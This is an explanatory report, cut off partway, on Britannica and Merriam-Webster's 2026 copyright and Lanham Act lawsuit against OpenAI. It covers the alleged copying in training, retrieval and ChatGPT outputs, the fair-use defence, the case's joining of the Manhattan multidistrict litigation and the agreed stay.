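# Britannica and Merriam-Webster v. OpenAI: the course of the lawsuit in the Manhattan federal court

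## What Britannica and Merriam-Webster filed in March 2026

On 13 March 2026, Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, filed a copyright and trademark lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. The case, *Encyclopaedia Britannica v. OpenAI* (No. 1:26-cv-02097), is before the federal court in Manhattan, formally the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York. The two publishers allege that OpenAI copied nearly 100,000 of their articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, that the chatbot also copies their work when it answers questions, and that it attributes to them statements they never made.

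No judge has ruled on any of these claims. The case is part of a multidistrict litigation (MDL), which puts separate federal lawsuits with common facts before one judge for pretrial proceedings. That judge, Sidney Stein, stayed the case on 21 April 2026 with the agreement of both sides. A stay pauses a case and its deadlines without deciding anything in it. The order, reprinted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026), ties the stay to the older suits against OpenAI, in which the parties have asked Stein to rule without a trial. He had not yet done so on 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) reviewed the litigation in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

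### The publishers and the failed licensing approach

Britannica began in Edinburgh in 1768 and gave up its 32-volume print edition in 2012. The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026) explained that its income now comes mostly from subscriptions and advertising on its websites. Both depend on people visiting, and the publishers argue that ChatGPT prevents those visits by giving readers a finished answer, whereas a search engine sends them to the page where the information is. Angelo (2026), in *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for ‘massive’ copyright infringement*, quotes the complaint's forecast of a downward spiral, in which lost revenue leads to less spending on editors, poorer articles and further losses of revenue.

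The publishers say they tried to sell OpenAI a licence before they sued. By their account, quoted in Courthouse News' *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*, they had an initial discussion with OpenAI in November 2024, and an OpenAI representative then rebuffed them. They also say OpenAI kept copying their work without paying, while signing licences with similar publishers. OpenAI's public statement about the lawsuit did not address these claims.

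If the publishers can prove the episode, it supports an argument that OpenAI knew whose material it was using. It also suggests a working market in which Britannica lost a fee that others collected. Ticong (2026), in *Britannica Sues OpenAI, Alleging Copyright Misuse and Brand Harm*, lists lost licensing value among the harms in the complaint. But a company can decline a licence without admitting that it needed one. It may sign some deals to get access to an archive, or to avoid a lawsuit, and still believe the law lets it train for free. The law professor Sag (2026), who is not a party to the older cases but supports OpenAI's fair-use defence in them, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licences of those kinds do not establish a broader market.

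After the rebuff, the publishers first sued a different company, Perplexity, which sells an AI "answer engine". They filed that complaint (Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, *Complaint*, 2025) in the same Manhattan court in September 2025. They sued OpenAI six months later on much the same theory. On 4 December 2026 Britannica sued a third AI company, Anthropic, in Delaware, according to Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026).

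The publishers filed on 13 March 2026, one day before the third anniversary of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, the model they single out. A copyright owner has three years to sue once a claim arises. The timing may be coincidence, and federal courts in New York usually count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have. Still, a plaintiff who can meet the stricter deadline has good reason to do so. Waiting for a ruling in the older cases would have shown the publishers what such a claim was worth before they spent money on it, and observers already expected a new suit to join the MDL and then be left idle. But a pending claim could also lead to a payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, which The Next Web called the largest settlement of the AI copyright wave so far.

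### Where the copying allegedly happens

The publishers allege that OpenAI copies their content when it trains a model, when ChatGPT looks something up, and when ChatGPT shows the user an answer. OpenAI trains a model before anyone puts a question to it, so Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait* is wrong to describe all three as happening with every request. The three kinds of copying leave different evidence, and a court may rule differently on each.

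The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the publishers' text to train its models. A developer trains a language model by collecting a very large body of text and adjusting the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. The publishers say OpenAI scraped their websites for this purpose. Their evidence is indirect because they cannot see OpenAI's datasets, and they concede that only OpenAI knows the full extent of what it took. They report that GPT-4 produced near-verbatim text from Britannica's articles on "Education" and "Tourism". A match that long is very unlikely to be chance, so the text was probably in the training material. OpenAI may have taken it from another website that had copied the articles, but using an unlicensed copy from a third party would still involve copying Britannica's text.

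The publishers also say that GPT-4 has "memorized" much of their content, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission*. Courts abroad have split on the separate question of whether a trained model itself contains copies. A Munich court found that song lyrics were embedded in the weights of two OpenAI models, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA. The High Court in London, ruling on Getty Images' suit against the image-generator company Stability AI, held that a model's weights store learned patterns and no works. Neither decision binds Judge Stein. The training claim also doesn't depend on the weights containing copies, because anyone who assembles a dataset makes copies in doing so.

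**Retrieval.** ChatGPT can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which it searches for pages relevant to the user's question, fetches their text, adds it to the model's input and generates an answer based on it. The publishers' retrieval claim treats this fetching and copying as a separate infringement. Their example about Alexander Hamilton's duel with Aaron Burr seems to belong to this claim. A user asked for ten things to know about the duel, in words that read like the headline of a Britannica article. ChatGPT allegedly returned the same quotations as the article in the same order and noted that Britannica had fact-checked the piece. That note suggests that ChatGPT fetched the page to answer the question, though Angelo, who describes the exchange, does not say how it obtained the text. Britannica cites a very similar answer about the duel in the suit against Anthropic, and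 Entangled Text identifies that one as a web answer.

In this example, Britannica mainly claims its editors' selection and arrangement of quotations. The prompt weakens the example because typing in what looks like a headline is close to asking for the article, and OpenAI could say that ordinary users do not do that.

The output claim concerns the text ChatGPT shows users. Asked how Merriam-Webster defines "plagiarize", ChatGPT allegedly gave the dictionary's definition word for word. The publishers point out that they have registered the dictionary with the US Copyright Office, which the owner of an American work must do before suing over it. The example is strong evidence of copying but weak evidence of harm, because it is one short definition that the user had asked for by the publisher's name. The publishers also complain of summaries and abridgements. These are probably far more common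 in ChatGPT's answers than word-for-word copies, but they are much harder to call copies, because copyright protects an article's wording and arrangement, not its facts.

The "Education" passage can support more than one claim because it is evidence about training and is itself an output.

### The five counts and what the publishers want

The complaint runs to 44 pages and sorts these allegations into five counts, each a separate legal ground for relief.

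| Count | Legal basis | What the publishers allege |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copyright infringement, inputs | 17 U.S.C. § 106(1), the right to reproduce a work | OpenAI copied their works for training and for RAG |
| 2. Copyright infringement, outputs | 17 U.S.C. § 106(2), the right to adapt a work | ChatGPT's answers copy or adapt their works |
| 3. Vicarious infringement | Court-made doctrine | OpenAI profits from infringement that it could control |
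| 4. Contributory infringement | Court-made doctrine | OpenAI helps bring about infringement by others |
| 5. False designation of origin and dilution | 15 U.S.C. § 1125(a) and (c), part of the Lanham Act | ChatGPT misuses their names and trademarks |

Piracy Monitor lists all five as copyright counts. Courthouse News has it right with four for copyright and one for trademarks.

The table shows that the training claim and the retrieval claim share a single count. A court could well separate them, since a company might have a good defence to one and a poor defence to the other. The second count pleads the outputs under § 106(2), which gives the owner control over "derivative works". A word-for-word answer is most naturally a reproduction, which § 106(1) covers, but the Copyright Act's definition of derivative works includes abridgments and condensations. The publishers are therefore relying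 on the summaries as well as the verbatim passages.

Vicarious and contributory infringement both require that someone else infringed first. In a case about a chatbot, that is likely to be its users, whose prompts call up the copied text. The publishers sued several OpenAI companies, so perhaps one could also be liable for another's infringement.

The fifth count is a Lanham Act claim. The law firm Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* identifies two harms in it. ChatGPT sometimes invents statements and attributes them to Britannica or Merriam-Webster, and it sometimes reproduces their text with parts missing and no sign of the gap. The publishers say that in both cases readers believe a trusted reference work has approved the result. They call this false designation of origin, which misleads people about where the text comes from, and dilution, which weakens or tarnishes a famous mark.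 They also allege that OpenAI knows this is happening. Reed Smith observes that the claim does not require proof that OpenAI copied protected expression, so in principle it could survive even if the training turned out to be lawful.

The publishers ask for money and a permanent injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. Ticong lists the money as statutory and actual damages, restitution of profits, attorneys' fees and costs. The publishers name no total, as Dawn's *Britannica sues OpenAI over AI training* (2026) noted. Britannica has since asked the court in its suit against Anthropic to order the destruction of models and training sets built with its articles. Ticong lists no such demand in the OpenAI suit.

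A copyright owner who wins can choose between actual damages, which cover its proven losses and the infringer's profits, and statutory damages, which the court sets for each work infringed. Statutory damages are normally $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 separate works, the total would be between $75 million and $15 billion. The real range is probably far lower, because statutory damages generally require that the owner registered the work before the infringement began, and the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. An encyclopedia looks much like a compilation, so the number of works Britannica owns could affect the award almost as much as whether OpenAI infringed them.

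### The stages of a civil case

A complaint starts a US civil case. It sets out what the plaintiff says happened and why the law should give a remedy, but it doesn't prove those claims.

The defendant can then file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation and raises any defences. Or it can first file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw out claims because the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. The motion is attractive when some claims look legally weak, because it can remove them before the expensive part of the case begins. It is little use against a claim that depends on disputed evidence, because the defendant has to take the plaintiff's facts as given. The result is often mixed. When OpenAI moved to dismiss six claims by the publisher Ziff Davis, one of the older plaintiffs in the MDL, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed two, narrowed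 another and let three go forward.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. Britannica and Merriam-Webster could gain much from it, because they can see little of OpenAI's datasets from outside. After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where no material fact is genuinely disputed. Whatever remains goes to trial, and the loser can appeal. The parties can settle at any time.

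The older cases are much further along. The New York Times, OpenAI and Microsoft presented their summary judgment arguments on 4 September 2026, and a trial may follow, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Britannica's case was stayed near the beginning. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright suits, recorded the complaint, an order for the publishers to explain why their case should not wait, and the stay, but no answer or motion to dismiss.

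### Fair use and OpenAI's reply

The defence that OpenAI has announced is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. It is for the defendant to establish. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives courts four factors to weigh together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
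- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Under the purpose factor, courts mainly ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose or character. The publishers argue in the complaint that ChatGPT repackages their expression and adds none of its own. According to Hendrix's summary, OpenAI and Microsoft say in the older cases that their models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them. The nature of the work is likely to help OpenAI somewhat, since reference books are highly factual and courts allow more copying from factual writing than from fiction. The amount used favours the publishers if OpenAI did copy whole articles, although courts have accepted complete copying where the new purpose required it. The allegations about lost visits and licence fees are relevant to the market factor.

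OpenAI's only known reply on the merits is a press statement from Monday 16 March 2026, the first working day after the filing. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI's models "are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use" (*Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI over AI training*, 2026). The spokesperson also told Courthouse News that ChatGPT enhances creativity, advances research and improves the daily lives of hundreds of millions of people.

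In its statement, OpenAI did not deny using Britannica's articles. Copyright still covers web pages that are "publicly available", so OpenAI's defence depends on fair use. The spokesperson invoked fair use for training but did not explicitly extend it to the pages that ChatGPT fetches or the answers it displays. OpenAI did not address the Lanham Act claim, and the four-factor fair use defence would not help there because it applies only to copyright infringement.

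## How the case joined the other suits against OpenAI

Britannica's case joined the other suits in the multidistrict litigation against OpenAI. Judge Stein's stay, as reprinted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, refers to "the other active cases in this multidistrict litigation". Stein had the case by early April, about three weeks after the filing, according to the same source's *Judge Stein ask Encyclopaedia Britannica, Merriam Webster Dictionary, and Gracenote* (2026). How the case reached him is less well documented, though the court rules allow few possibilities.

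### How multidistrict litigation works

Congress created the procedure in 1968, after plaintiffs had filed more than 1,800 antitrust suits against makers of electrical equipment in 33 district courts. The statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1407 (*Multidistrict litigation*), applies when civil cases in different federal districts share at least one question of fact. A panel of seven federal judges, whom the Chief Justice picks from different circuits (the regions of the federal appeals courts), can send such cases to one district. At least four judges must agree to the transfer, and the panel must find that it would be convenient for the parties and witnesses and make the litigation fairer and more efficient.

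A transfer covers the pretrial stage, which in practice is most of a lawsuit because it includes discovery, motions to dismiss and summary judgment. A case that survives this stage must return to its original district for trial. A party can challenge a transfer only by asking an appeals court for an extraordinary writ, which courts rarely grant, and it can't challenge a refusal to transfer at all.

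### The panel's order of April 2025

OpenAI asked for the MDL. In October 2024, some of the media companies suing it had warned against "forcing too many cooks into the same kitchen", according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. In December, OpenAI told the courts in New York and California that it would go to the panel anyway. It wanted all the suits in the Northern District of California, where it is based. Microsoft, a defendant in several of the New York suits, accepted either court. Almost all the plaintiffs who responded opposed the plan.

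On 3 April 2025 the panel granted the request but chose Manhattan. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) lists twelve suits.

| Suits | Plaintiffs | Where they began |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, Alter, Basbanes | Book authors | Manhattan |
| Tremblay, Silverman, Chabon | Book authors | Northern California |
| Millette | YouTube creators | Northern California |
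| New York Times, Daily News, Center for Investigative Reporting | News publishers | Manhattan |
| Raw Story, The Intercept | News sites alleging that OpenAI stripped out copyright information | Manhattan |

The plaintiffs had argued that these suits were too different to combine. The authors complained about training, while the newspapers also complained about what the chatbots wrote. Raw Story and The Intercept relied on a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing details such as an author's name from a work. The panel accepted these differences but thought they mattered less than the shared evidence, since every plaintiff would need to know how OpenAI had trained its models. A single judge could still put different claims on separate tracks.

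The plaintiffs also said that the cases were too far along and that the judges on the two coasts were already coordinating. But lawyers had taken only four depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial, and the class actions alone needed at least forty more. The two sides also hadn't agreed on how to avoid questioning the same OpenAI witnesses twice.

OpenAI got a single judge, but not in the court it had asked for. Eight of the twelve suits were already in Manhattan, and Judge Stein had six of them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025) pointed out that he had also ruled against OpenAI in key decisions. The article added that having one judge benefits OpenAI because plaintiffs get fewer chances to find an approach that works.

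The order moved only the four California suits. Stein received the other two Manhattan suits from judges in the same courthouse, Raw Story's from Judge McMahon and The Intercept's from Judge Rakoff, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bio of Judge Stein* (2025).

More suits have joined the litigation since, including those by Ziff Davis, the California Newspapers Partnership and the media-data company Gracenote. The News cases are the suits by the Times, the Daily News papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis that have reached summary judgment. The Class cases are the authors' suits, led by the Authors Guild's.

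Stein decides the motions that can end a claim. His *Order Referring Cases to a Magistrate Judge* (2025) gave Magistrate Judge Ona Wang general pretrial matters (scheduling, discovery, settlement and motions that don't dispose of a claim). A party can object to her orders before Stein. OpenAI objected to her order of 13 May 2025 on preserving evidence, and Stein agreed in *Order* (2025) to hear oral argument on the objection.

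### Transfer from another district

A suit filed outside Manhattan needs a transfer order from the panel to join the MDL. Under the rules of the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2026), it is a "potential tag-along action" if it shares questions of fact with the suits already in the MDL. Parties and lawyers in the MDL who are also involved in the new suit must tell the panel about it. The panel's clerk can then issue a conditional transfer order, which the clerk holds for seven days. If nobody objects, the order goes to the Manhattan court and takes effect there. A party that objects must then file a motion to cancel the transfer, and the panel's judges decide. If the clerk concludes that the suit doesn't belong in the MDL, any party may still ask the panel to transfer it.

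Emmerich Newspapers, a Mississippi chain, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the federal court for southern Mississippi on 2 October 2026, together with the owner of a California paper and four publishing companies under the Coopwood name. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Newspaper Chain Emmerich* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the defendants copied tens of thousands of articles and that OpenAI removed author credits and copyright notices. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that the panel has since conditionally transferred the suit to Stein. At that point, a suit by a second Mississippi publisher, Boone Newsmedia, was still in its original court. PayAuthors' *Mississippi newspaper publisher Boone Newsmedia sues Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement* (2026) gives its filing date as 30 October.

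Emmerich would probably struggle to stay out of the MDL if it objected. Its claims closely resemble those of news publishers already there, and in 2025 the panel sent Stein even the YouTube creators' suit, which it considered the most unusual of the twelve.

The parties can also agree to a transfer. The author John Carreyrou had sued several AI companies in a single California case. *Following a joint stipulation, Judge Thompson severs Carreyrou v. OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported in February that the judge there had split off the claims against OpenAI so that they could go to the MDL. Although the parties had agreed, the transfer took more than two months. *John Carreyrou’s copyright suit v. OpenAI now officially joined with MDL cases* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that the claims had reached Stein by early May under a new Manhattan case number.

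### Assignment within the Manhattan court

The panel is not involved when a plaintiff files in Manhattan to begin with. Its rules exclude such "direct-filed" suits from the tag-along process, and a party can instead request the MDL judge under the local court's rules. The statute covers only cases pending in different districts, so when some plaintiffs suggested an MDL limited to suits already in Manhattan in 2025, the panel called the idea "a nonstarter."

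Under the Southern District of New York's *Rules for the Division of Business Among District Judges* (2026), the clerk normally assigns a new civil case by lot. A plaintiff who believes that its case is related to an earlier one must disclose this on the civil cover sheet, a form that accompanies the complaint, and give reasons in a Related Case Statement. The case then goes to the judge who has the related case with the lowest docket number. Among the suits against OpenAI, the Authors Guild's 2023 case, which is before Stein, has the lowest number.

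The judge considers whether the cases:

- concern the same or similar parties, property or events;
- overlap substantially in their facts;
- could produce conflicting orders;
- would cause substantial duplicated work, delay or expense if different judges had them.

Sharing a legal issue or having the same parties isn't enough to make two cases related. Even if the judge accepts the case as related, a committee of the chief judge and two colleagues can disagree, in which case the clerk assigns it at random. The defendant can also start the process by writing to the judge who drew the case, who refers the question onward if he or she thinks the cases are related.

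Britannica's case almost certainly reached Stein as a related case. The publishers filed in Manhattan, which rules out a transfer by the panel. Random assignment could have given Stein the case, but Gracenote had filed a similar suit three days earlier, and Law360's *Gracenote Media Services, LLC v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) lists him as the judge in that suit too. He would be unlikely to get both cases at random within a week in a court with dozens of judges.

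Who asked for the case to be assigned to Stein is not established. Neither the order to show cause nor the stay, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported them, describes how the case came to him. The cover sheet and any Related Case Statement would show who asked. The publishers are more likely to have done so, because the rules call for a party to claim that its case is related when it files, and the overlap with the older suits was obvious. But just after the filing, Chat GPT Is Eating the World predicted that the case would be "transferred" to the MDL, so it may have started with another judge. If so, OpenAI may have made a later request, or the court may have taken a few days to process the publishers' request.

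### What joining changes and what stays separate

With the suits joined, one judge now decides the questions they share. This mattered for Raw Story's suit, which Judge McMahon had dismissed because she found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. Stein had reached a different result on the same issue in the Times's suit. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes how Raw Story asked him to reconsider the dismissal once both suits were before him. With separate judges, the conflict would probably have had to wait for an appeal.

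The cases are also largely administered together. In *Case Management Order No. 1* (2025), Stein required the parties to file papers on both the MDL's docket and the docket of each case concerned. He said he intended to appoint lead counsel from among the plaintiffs' lawyers, and he barred summary judgment motions without his permission.

Joining could help Britannica most in discovery. Even before the panel's order, OpenAI and Microsoft had produced petabytes of data from their training sets. In January 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, Law360 reported. In April news organisations and authors jointly got more time to question an OpenAI employee who had come unprepared to an earlier deposition, according to Law360's *In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. If Britannica gets access to this evidence, it can avoid many of the disputes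 over what OpenAI must produce. It would still have to search the material for its own articles, which the earlier plaintiffs had no reason to do, and it had no say in what they requested.

The lawsuits remain separate. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gelboim v. Bank of America Corp.* (2015). Ellen Gelboim and Linda Zacher had sued several banks in the Manhattan court over the alleged manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Their suit became part of an MDL of more than 60 cases. The judge dismissed their only claim while other plaintiffs' claims continued, and the appeals court refused to hear their appeal because the MDL was unfinished. The Supreme Court unanimously held that cases in an MDL "ordinarily retain their separate identities", so an order that ends one of them is final and the losing side can appeal immediately.

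The Court gave a practical reason as well as a textual one. A losing party has 30 days to appeal, and if that period began only when the whole MDL ended, there might be no judgment then to trigger it. The Court also recognised an exception for plaintiffs who replace their individual complaints with a joint "master complaint", which can merge their cases until the pretrial stage is over.

Britannica and Merriam-Webster keep their own complaint, defendants and eventual judgment. Judge Stein treated Ziff Davis's suit that way when he ruled on its complaint alone. If he dismissed all five of Britannica's counts, the publishers could appeal immediately, even with the Times's case still open. If he dismissed only some, they would normally have to wait until the rest were decided or get his permission to appeal early. A judgment against the Times would not decide Britannica's case, but the publishers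 would then have to persuade the same judge that their case was different.

### Why the publishers may have chosen Manhattan

The publishers haven't explained their choice of court, so the reasons here are inferences. The simplest is that they would have ended up before Stein anyway. If they had sued in Chicago, where Britannica is based, OpenAI would have had to report the suit to the panel as an obvious tag-along. Filing in Manhattan was also faster. The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright* reported that a coalition that owns the papers sued there on 24 June 2026. Five days later Stein asked the coalition why its case should not wait, according to Mealey's *Judge: Publishers Must Explain Why AI Copyright Suit Should Not Be Stayed* (2026).

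The publishers also knew the court from their suit against Perplexity. Law360's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* shows that case before a different judge, Jennifer Rochon, and it isn't part of the OpenAI litigation. Convenience was probably a small factor in their choice of court, since Britannica later sued Anthropic in Delaware. Stein's early rulings against OpenAI may have mattered more, and so may OpenAI's own preference for California, which gave a plaintiff some reason to avoid suing there.

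Filing in Chicago would have given Britannica a chance at a hometown jury and a different appeals court. Emmerich's suit must return to Mississippi if it survives the pretrial stage, so a local jury could decide it, and an appeal from that trial would go to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. Britannica's case has no other district to return to, so any trial would be in Manhattan, and any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which will probably also hear the appeals in the older cases. But a Chicago filing would have helped only if the case reached trial, and Stein would still have made the pretrial rulings, applying the Second Circuit's reading of federal copyright law.

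## The order to show cause and the agreed stay

In early April 2026, Stein issued an order to show cause, which required Britannica and Merriam-Webster to explain by 15 April why their suit should not wait for the summary judgment rulings in the older cases. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that Gracenote got the same deadline in its own suit. The plaintiffs in both suits did not oppose waiting. On 21 April, Stein stayed both suits by signing a stipulation in each, an agreement between the parties that takes effect as an order once the judge signs it.

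### Why a stay was likely

The parties in the older cases had almost finished gathering evidence when Britannica sued. Fact discovery had been due to close two weeks earlier, on 27 February 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

In a joint letter to Stein on 18 March, *In Re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litig* (2026), Annette Hurst for Microsoft, Robert Van Nest for OpenAI, and Justin Nelson and Davida Brook for the plaintiffs reported that the parties had produced more than a million documents, not counting source code and several very large collections of data. The parties had also taken more than 180 depositions, up from the four that the panel had counted when it created the MDL a year earlier. A limited number of depositions remained, along with some further data that Magistrate Judge Wang had ordered on 10 March and the motions still before her. The lawyers expected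 to serve 35 to 40 expert reports and wanted three more weeks for the remaining steps.

Adding Britannica to that schedule would have disrupted it. Its lawyers would have needed to search OpenAI's training data for their clients' articles and probably to question some OpenAI employees again. OpenAI would have wanted Britannica's records on web traffic, subscriptions and licensing. Either the older cases would have had to wait for this work, or Britannica would have had to proceed separately, some way behind them.

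Chat GPT Is Eating the World had predicted a stay when the publishers sued, and in April it wrote that their lawyers must have expected one. Gracenote's lawyers had even more reason to expect a stay because, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted, they had filed a statement that their case was related to the MDL. After asking for the MDL judge because the cases overlapped, they could hardly deny the overlap a month later. Britannica's lawyers had the same difficulty if they filed a similar statement.

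Stein issued the order to show cause without waiting for OpenAI to request a stay. Ordinarily the party that wants a stay has to justify it, but this order required the plaintiffs to argue against one first. He had issued a similar order in December 2025 in a suit by the California Newspapers Partnership. That order was two sentences long and contained no reasoning. It gave the plaintiffs 11 days to reply and let the defendants respond afterwards. Such an order decides nothing, but lawyers would infer from it that the judge was leaning towards a stay.

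### The terms of the stipulation

The stipulation has three terms, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World reprinted in full. The first stops all proceedings and deadlines in Britannica's suit "pending resolution of summary judgment motions in the other active cases". This relieved OpenAI of its deadline to respond to the complaint, which is normally 21 days from formal delivery, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if the defendant agrees to skip formal delivery. It also prevented discovery from beginning.

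When both sides agreed to the stay in April, nobody had yet filed the motions it depends on. The parties to the older cases filed them in September, so the wait would be at least several months. In March, commenting on the request for three more weeks, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) had called a summary judgment decision in 2026 less likely.

Britannica's stipulation refers to "the other active cases" without listing them, which is broader than Stein's wording in December. His order to the California papers listed the docket numbers of four suits, those by the Times, the Daily News papers, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting. Read naturally, the stipulation also covers Ziff Davis's suit and the authors' Class cases, so a ruling for or against the newspapers alone might not be enough to end the stay.

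The second term requires the parties to file a joint status report within 30 days of the rulings, proposing a conference with the judge and any further steps the decision requires. It is not entirely clear when the 30 days begin. If Stein decides the News cases in one opinion and the Class cases months later, one side could count from the first ruling and the other from the last. The first term supports the later date, because the motions in the other active cases would not all be resolved until then. Stein could easily settle the question with a short order.

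The stipulation requires a report after Stein's own rulings, not after any appeals. Either side could then ask for a longer pause. A losing side in the older cases will very probably appeal to the Second Circuit, which could take another year or more.

Under the third term, any party may ask Stein to lift the stay early "for good cause shown", and may seek "any other appropriate relief" in the meantime. The parties did not define good cause. Obvious candidates would be a serious risk of losing evidence or a settlement of the older cases, since there might then be no summary judgment ruling to start the 30 days. The clause on other relief lets the publishers request a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the alleged copying while the case is pending. They would have to show that they were likely to win and that money could not repair the harm, and their agreement to wait would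 make such harm more difficult to show.

During the stay, OpenAI can keep running ChatGPT as before, at its own risk if a court later finds infringement. Both sides must still preserve relevant evidence, because that duty comes from the dispute itself and doesn't depend on a discovery deadline. The publishers also keep their filing date of 13 March, which protects the claims in their complaint from the three-year limit. That date does not protect claims they left out, such as any they might have against Microsoft, which the Times sued but they did not.

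The terms do not give Britannica the right to see the evidence from the older cases. The publishers could have asked for a copy in exchange for their agreement, and perhaps they did. Without a copy, they will learn what OpenAI's files contain only from public court papers, and the parties have asked to keep parts of those papers sealed.

### The law on stays

A federal judge's authority to pause a case comes from *Landis v. North American Co.*, a 1936 Supreme Court decision. Two utility holding companies had sued in Washington to block a new federal law that regulated them. The government wanted their suits paused until a test case against another company in New York was decided. The companies objected that they were not parties to that case and should not have to wait for it.

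The Court held that a judge may stay one suit to await another even if the parties and the issues are not identical. It based this power on every court's control over its own caseload, "with economy of time and effort for itself, for counsel, and for litigants", in a passage that Stein quoted in his ruling on Ziff Davis's complaint. But if a stay might harm someone else, the party requesting it must make a clear case that going forward would be a hardship. A court should rarely make one litigant wait while another settles the law for both. The Court also found that the stay in that case should not have extended beyond the trial court's decision in the other suit and through the appeals.

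Britannica's stay is within that last limit because it lasts only until Stein's own rulings. The publishers also agreed to it, which removes most of the concern about forcing a litigant to stand aside.

*Landis* gives a judge little guidance on how to weigh the competing interests in an ordinary case. Courts in the Second Circuit therefore use five factors, named after *Kappel v. Comfort*, a 1996 decision of the Manhattan court:

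- the plaintiff's interest in proceeding quickly, and the harm it would suffer from delay;
- the defendant's interests and the burden on it;
- the interests of the courts;
- the interests of people who are not parties to the case;
- the public interest.

The factors have no fixed weights, so a good deal depends on the judge. Four months before Britannica's stay, Stein had shown how he applies them.

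### The partial stay in Ziff Davis

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and other websites, joined the MDL in 2025, while discovery was still under way. At first, OpenAI asked Stein to stay only three of the nine claims, if they survived its motion to dismiss, and everything concerning models not already part of the MDL.

Stein dismissed two of the three claims on 15 December 2025. In the remaining claim, Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had distributed copies of its articles without their copyright information. This required largely the same proof as another Ziff Davis claim, which OpenAI was not trying to stay, that OpenAI had removed that information. Stein let the distribution claim proceed because OpenAI had not persuaded him that investigating the additional element, distribution, would greatly expand discovery or delay the MDL.

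Stein stayed Ziff Davis's suit as to nine models that the older plaintiffs had not put in issue: six from OpenAI's "o" series, such as o1 and o3, and three from its GPT series, including GPT-5. Investigating them would have required more witnesses and documents. Stein considered that a significant burden on OpenAI and thought the delay would hurt everyone waiting for an answer on the main copyright questions.

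Stein relied on the public's interest in a speedy resolution both to let the distribution claim go ahead, because it would cause no delay, and to hold back the newer models, which would slow the case down. He seems to have been asking how much extra discovery each part of the suit would add to the MDL, and he didn't work through the five factors one at a time.

The argument over Ziff Davis's place in the schedule continued after the ruling. OpenAI soon complained that Ziff Davis had fallen behind in discovery and was seeking a separate track, and moved to stay the entire suit, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. The attempt evidently did not succeed, because the joint letter of 18 March still included Ziff Davis among the News cases that were preparing expert reports.

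### The five factors in Britannica's case

Stein did not have to apply the factors to Britannica, because the parties agreed to the stay. If they had not, the publishers' best argument would have come from the first factor. Their complaint, which Angelo quoted, describes a downward spiral in which they are already losing readers and revenue, so waiting a year or two could cost them more than interest on a future award. They also want an injunction, as Dawn reported, and a stay would delay any injunction they might win.

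Their own conduct weakened that argument. They sued more than two years after the Times and almost three years after OpenAI released GPT-4. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's coverage of the case also mentions no request for a preliminary injunction. A judge would reasonably wonder why plaintiffs who had waited so long could not wait for a ruling already on the calendar. Money can also make up for much of the harm, and OpenAI, which Angelo's article values at $730 billion, appeared able to pay.

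The burden on OpenAI favoured a stay, because without one the company would have had to start discovery with a new opponent while preparing expert reports and summary judgment papers against the older ones. Some of that work might have proved unnecessary. If Stein accepts the fair-use defence for training, much of the evidence about how OpenAI trained its models will matter less to Britannica's suit, and if he rejects it, OpenAI may prefer to settle. The argument is weaker for claims that raise separate questions, particularly the trademark claim, to which fair use under the Copyright Act is no defence.

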